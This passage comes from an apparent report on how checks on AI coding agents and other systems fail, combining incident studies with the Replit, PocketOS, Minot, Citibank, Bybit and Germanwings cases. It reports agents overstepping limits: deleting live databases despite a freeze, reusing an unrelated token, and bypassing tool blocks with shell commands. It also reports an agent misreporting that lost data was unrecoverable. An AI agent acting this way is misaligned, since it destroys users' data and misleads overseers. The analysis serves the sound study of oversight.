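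The same kind of review caught more in both the comparison and the experiment on paid testers, but the comparison gives little evidence of how large the difference is in ordinary use. Anthropic's rollout could provide better evidence. The automatic reviewer became the default later for large organisations than for most other subscribers, so researchers could compare how harm changed in the two groups, as they did with states that introduced waiting periods for guns. They would need to count harm in all sessions, or in a random sample, rather than only in flagged ones.

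### How often agents do lasting damage

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how common lasting damage is. The team, which checked its model against experts, searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 90.5% of these, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust, and in 8.4% the agent had done damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 (0.07%), or about one per 1,900 sessions, involved damage that was hard to reverse.

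In most of the 11 cases, an agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that nobody had saved to the project. In five cases, the damage reached systems outside the project, where undoing changes within the project could not reverse it.

The true number could be considerably higher. Tang and colleagues counted only harm that a developer complained about in the conversation, so they missed anything discovered later. They also relied on the model's severity ratings, and a few misjudged cases would greatly change a count of 11. About 5,800 of their sessions came from an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' data, so the two studies are not fully independent.

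Even if the count is right, it covers agents working with people who correct them. Of the 1,504 problems that someone visibly resolved during the conversation, the agent fixed 3% unprompted and 91% after the developer objected. Agents that run unattended overnight may do lasting damage more often.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Most came from GitHub's issue pages, and others from social media, forums and blogs. The reports include 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 by hand to develop their categories, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

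In reports of harm or attacks that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. The agent usually kept working without responding to the loss.

User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to make a sensible decision; six reports involved both. In one case, a user switched off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

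These counts do not show that automatic approval is more dangerous than answering prompts. Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports, but 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions begin with checks off. The comparison is crude, since the reports cover 13 agent programs and some users may not have mentioned which mode they were in. Still, the share would have to be much larger to show a strong effect. People who post a complaint may also prefer to blame the tool, so Zhong and colleagues may have undercounted careless approvals.

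Faults in the program around the model contributed to 218 reports, more than user review did. In 77 of them, a rule blocked one of the agent's tools, but the agent could do the same thing with a shell command. A more attentive user could not have prevented those failures if the program never prompted the user for approval.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, shows the agent what each command altered, and asks the user only about access to sensitive files. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary setup and needed the user less. The test didn't measure how carefully people examine the final list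 of changes, and someone who approves 97% of prompts may accept that list as quickly.

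## Cases in which several checks failed

Counts of approvals and complaints rarely show what each reviewer saw before a wrong action went through. For a few large failures, however, investigators, judges or the people involved have published enough to reconstruct the whole chain of checks. The six cases in the table, two of which involve coding agents, cover four types of failure: there was no check at the decisive point, people skipped a check, several reviewers relied on one faulty source, or the action taken differed from the one reviewers had approved.

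| Case | Checks that existed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replit database deletion, 2025 | Written instructions to change nothing | No check at the decisive point |
| PocketOS database deletion, 2026 | Written rules for the agent; a 48-hour delay on only one route to deletion | No check at the decisive point |
| Minot nuclear flight, 2007 | Four verifications before take-off | Checks skipped |
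| Citibank's Revlon payment, 2020 | Approval by three people | One faulty source |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | Signatures from several people | Approval of something other than what was done |
| Germanwings crash, 2015 | Medical checks; a second pilot, who had left the cockpit | No check at the decisive point |

Some cases fit more than one type, and the table gives the one that seems to have mattered most.

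### Replit: a freeze that existed only in messages

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. After nine days the agent deleted the application's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no setting that enforced a freeze. Lemkin also had not realised that the application used a single database for both testing and live data. The agent could therefore delete live records throughout the freeze, and no program intercepted its commands.

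Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked at empty query results and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. This answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model composes such answers from the conversation, including the user's accusations, and may have no reliable access to what produced its earlier action. Whatever prompted the command, the loss was possible because the database was shared.

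The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit had backups, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a statement quoted by The Stack that a whole project could be restored with one click. Lemkin recovered the data, but a user who believed the agent would have lost it permanently. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. After an incident, people should use a source other than the agent that caused it to find out whether data can be recovered.

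Replit began separating test databases from live ones within days. According to its current documentation, the agent can no longer modify the live database, though for most apps it can read a copy. Changes to the database's structure reach the live database only when the user publishes the app. At that point Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy, and waits for approval.

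This puts a check where the harm would happen, but the check is still a permission prompt. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the renaming when asked, Replit drops the data in that column. When an entire live database is removed, there is also a seven-day delay during which support staff can restore it. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risking changes. SaaStr doubted that this amounted to a real freeze.

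### PocketOS: a delay on one route but not the other

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours later, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered.

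The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a single deletion request, which took nine seconds.

Several safeguards might have stopped this. The agent had written rules against running destructive commands that nobody had requested, but nothing enforced them. The separation between test and live systems failed because the agent wrongly assumed that the volume belonged only to the test side. The token should not have been able to delete the volume, since Crane had created it to manage web addresses. Railway could have asked for confirmation, but it immediately carried out deletions that software requested through its programming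 interface. The backups disappeared from view along with the volume.

Railway did have a suitable safeguard in its dashboard, the route people mostly used. Customers who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to change their minds. Agents mostly used the programming interface, which had no such delay, as Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's response to the incident.

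Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or one environment, though the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Both may be largely right. A token limited to the test environment would have stopped this deletion. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage addresses in its live system, a token limited to that system could still have deleted the live volume, unless Railway could also limit which operations it allowed. Only one of the options Abdelwahab lists has permissions that detailed, and it is meant for outside applications.

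PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and emails while rental customers waited at the counter. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies off site in case of disaster. PocketOS could therefore recover the data only by asking Railway and waiting.

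#### A warning eleven days earlier

On 13 April another Railway customer had lost a live database through the same programming interface. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer describes finding two conflicting volumes and deleting the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The thread ends there, with no report that the data was recovered.

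Staff at Railway therefore knew of the gap, and the earlier loss, according to the customer, involved an ordinary human mix-up. If someone had treated that complaint as a report of a product fault, Railway might have closed the gap before the agent found it. Reviews after incidents are worthwhile because they can teach such lessons, but here the lesson came only after a second incident.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through both routes, and to backups. In an August exchange on its support forum, a customer who wanted to delete an unused volume learned that nobody, including staff, could shorten the wait (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). This inflexibility is part of the protection, because an agent can't persuade anyone to shorten the delay either.

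The 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS, where Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less with an archive that nobody opens. If an agent deleted one on a Friday afternoon, the delay would end on Sunday, before anyone was back at work.

Crane also asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete on its own, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message. An agent could complete the first on its own, since it can supply a name as easily as it supplies a token. Approval by text message would at least involve a person.

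### Minot: four verifications that nobody carried out properly

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew more than 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, carrying six nuclear warheads that its crew did not know about. This happened even though Minot had a check at every handover.

The plan was to move twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six on a pylon under each wing. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the trouble began when staff replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another, whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews worked from each day, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had removed the warheads from that pylon's missiles.

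A cruise missile looks the same from outside with or without a warhead, so the procedure required four groups in turn to establish what each missile carried: the crew that opened the store, the crew that towed the pylon, the crew chief who received it at the aircraft, and the aircrew. The first group did not do this properly, and the next three did not follow the procedure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* recounts that the aircrew officer who made the last check inspected only one of the pylons, the one with the inert missiles.

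The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a hearing on the incident, shows that a deputy maintenance chief noticed before take-off that the pylon's number was not the planned one. He did not report it, and the flight went ahead. An Air Force general who had investigated the flight agreed that about 25 people had failed to do something their duties required.

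The four checks were far from independent, because every group believed the missiles were inert. Shortcuts had also weakened each check over the years. Crews were supposed to spend about 45 minutes verifying every missile in the store before starting any other work, but they had taken to attaching the pylon to the towing vehicle while the verification was still under way. A single sheet of paper had replaced the cones and placards around inert pylons. Crews moving bomber weapons no longer signed for them by serial number at each handover, although crews handling land-based missiles still did. Some people did not think "verify" on their checklists meant a physical inspection.

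Nobody above the local wing had properly reviewed these changes. Inspectors also missed them, and some inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

#### The check that worked

The weapons stood unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours, until the local towing crew came to collect the missiles, followed the procedure and found the warheads. The crew members had presumably expected inert missiles too, so they succeeded because they looked, not because they had better information.

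By then the Air Force had gone more than 36 hours without knowing where the warheads were. For part of that time, the bomber sat on the ground at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. The warheads came back undamaged. The Defense Science Board called the incident a possible "just-in-time rescue", provided that lasting corrections followed.

The board recommended storing nuclear and inert missiles in separate buildings and bringing back signed handovers with serial numbers. Recording serial numbers makes a skipped check harder to conceal. A nurse or an airman can sign for a check without looking, but an airman has to go up to the missile to copy its number. The squadron's records already listed each pylon's missiles and warheads by serial number, so checking the missiles against those records should have exposed the mistake at the first handover. The board also warned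 that better procedures alone could not rule out a repeat while attention to the nuclear mission stayed low.

### Citibank: three people with the same wrong belief

On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent nearly $900 million, because the payment also included the entire principal, which was not due until 2023. The three people who approved the payment had carried out their checks.

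According to Judge Jesse Furman's ruling after the trial, a contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. The bank's software could make this interest payment only by treating the loan as if Revlon were repaying all of it. Staff therefore had to fill in three fields to divert the principal to an internal account, but all three people believed one field was enough.

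The second and third reviewers approved the entry because it matched what they thought a correct entry looked like. The bank's manual required all three fields, so a reviewer who worked from the manual would have found the error. A fourth colleague with the same training might have approved the entry too.

The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the same warning would have appeared for a correct payment. A warning that showed the amount, $894 million, would have contradicted what every reviewer expected.

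Staff discovered the mistake the next day. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to Choate (2022), a law firm, but fund managers acting for other lenders refused to give back more than $500 million. Furman ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. The bank's reputation for careful checking made the mistake harder to reverse. Furman found that the managers had reasonably believed the payment was intentional, partly because an error of this size by such a bank seemed so improbable.

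The Second Circuit set that ruling aside in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), more than two years after the payment.

### Bybit: valid signatures on a different transaction

In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by deceiving the people who had to approve a transfer, which nobody had tried to do at Citibank. The money was in a wallet that required several people, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, to sign before it could be moved.

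The thieves tampered with the outside service that displayed transactions to Bybit's signers. Each signer expected a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets and saw one on the screen, but signed a different instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Every signature was genuine and tied to the exact instruction that ran, but the signers had been shown a false picture of that instruction. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose tying approval of an agent's action to a fingerprint of that action, which protects against changes made after the review. This would not have exposed the fraud, because the fingerprint would have matched.

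Additional signers would have seen the same false information. One signer who read the instruction through a separate program from another supplier would have been a better safeguard than several more signers. The devices that held the signing keys could have provided this independent check, but they did not display the transaction in a form that people could easily understand.

The same weakness exists, even with no thief involved, when an agent describes its own action in a permission prompt. To fix this, a program outside the agent can produce the description from the command itself, or from a trial run like the one Wu and colleagues tested.

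Most of the money has not been recovered. Two months after the theft, Zhou reported that less than 4% of it had been frozen. Bybit could not reverse the theft, but it covered its customers' losses with its own funds and loans.

### Germanwings: adding a second person brings risks too

Within days of a disaster in March 2015, European airlines took the obvious step of adding the check that had been missing, but many later removed it.

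On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door, and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An earlier safeguard, the stronger cockpit doors that airlines had installed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, contributed to the crash because a person inside could keep out even a pilot who knew the emergency code.

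The medical checks had already failed. French investigators found that several doctors had treated the co-pilot for mental illness in the preceding months and that one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. None had told the aviation authorities, and the information never reached anyone who could ground him. Doctors in Germany had to weigh strict confidentiality against a duty to warn, which the law did not clearly define.

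Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that at least two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would come in and could open the door if something went wrong. US airlines already did this.

In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, announced in 2017 that it would drop the rule. German airlines said their reviews had found no gain in safety. Swapping a flight attendant for a pilot meant opening the door more often or for longer, which gave a hijacker more opportunity. It also left many more employees alone in the cockpit with one pilot. Sagan had raised the same objection to extra guards at nuclear sites, any of whom might be the attacker.

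The rule's benefit was also uncertain. A flight attendant might have let the captain back in, and a second person's presence might have deterred a pilot planning a crash. But a determined pilot can overpower a colleague or, at low altitude, put an aircraft beyond recovery within seconds. The rule improves safety only if it prevents more attacks by pilots than it enables by others, and both are far too rare for any airline to measure. EASA's decision to leave the matter to the airlines reflects this uncertainty.

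A second reviewer who needs the password to a live database creates a similar but smaller risk. Giving the reviewer a read-only copy, as Replit now does for its agent, avoids most of that risk.

### Why cases cannot show how often checks fail

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but not to show how often it happens. The Bybit case shows that several valid signatures do not guarantee that the signers knew what they were signing. A single case can also point to a repair, as when Railway extended its delay to the second route.

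Any error that gets through a chain of checks has passed every check in it, however good the chain is. Suppose two banks each have three reviewers who must approve every payment, and 1,000 wrong payments a year reach the reviewers at each bank. The reviewers stop 999 of them at the first bank and 900 at the second. If each bank then investigates its largest loss, both inquiries will find that three people approved a payment they should have refused. A reader could not tell from these findings that the second bank fails a hundred times as often as the first.

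Inquiries are also prone to hindsight. The Defense Science Board spoke to other bomber crews and found confusion about the same procedures, so the shortcuts had probably occurred in many transfers that ended well. An inspector who saw them on an ordinary day could not have known that one would put warheads in the air. This doesn't excuse the shortcuts, but a list of broken rules overstates how clearly the people involved could have foreseen the danger.

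Publicity affects which cases become known. Crane's post about PocketOS drew worldwide attention and a detailed public reply from Railway. The customer who had lost a database eleven days earlier got one answer on a support forum, although the outcome recorded there is worse. Similar losses at companies that never posted about them remain unknown.

The parties also have reasons to tell the story in their favour. Crane had already contacted lawyers and blamed both Cursor and Railway, while Railway had customers to reassure. Their accounts are most reliable where they agree or where an older record supports them. For instance, the employee's answer of 13 April, written before the dispute, confirms that the programming interface deleted volumes immediately.

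Records of near misses could supply some of the missing numbers, because they show which errors a check stopped. The near miss at Barksdale became public only because the failure before it was so serious. Most successful checks leave no trace beyond a refused request. Aviation authorities collect confidential reports of near misses for this reason, and an agent system could collect them more easily by logging every action that a check blocks.

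Comparing the logs of two checks gives an estimate of how many wrong actions both missed. Suppose a reviewer and an auditor separately judge the same proposed actions, neither knowing the other's answers. The reviewer correctly flags 40 as wrong and the auditor 30, with 24 on both lists. The reviewer therefore caught 24 of the auditor's 30, or 80%. If the reviewer caught the same share of all the wrong actions, there were about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46 different actions, so about four got past both checks. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

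The method assumes that the two checks miss different actions. If both tend to miss the same ones, the true number is higher than the estimate. At Citibank, everyone held the same mistaken belief about the software, so comparing the reviewers' lists would have suggested that nothing was wrong.
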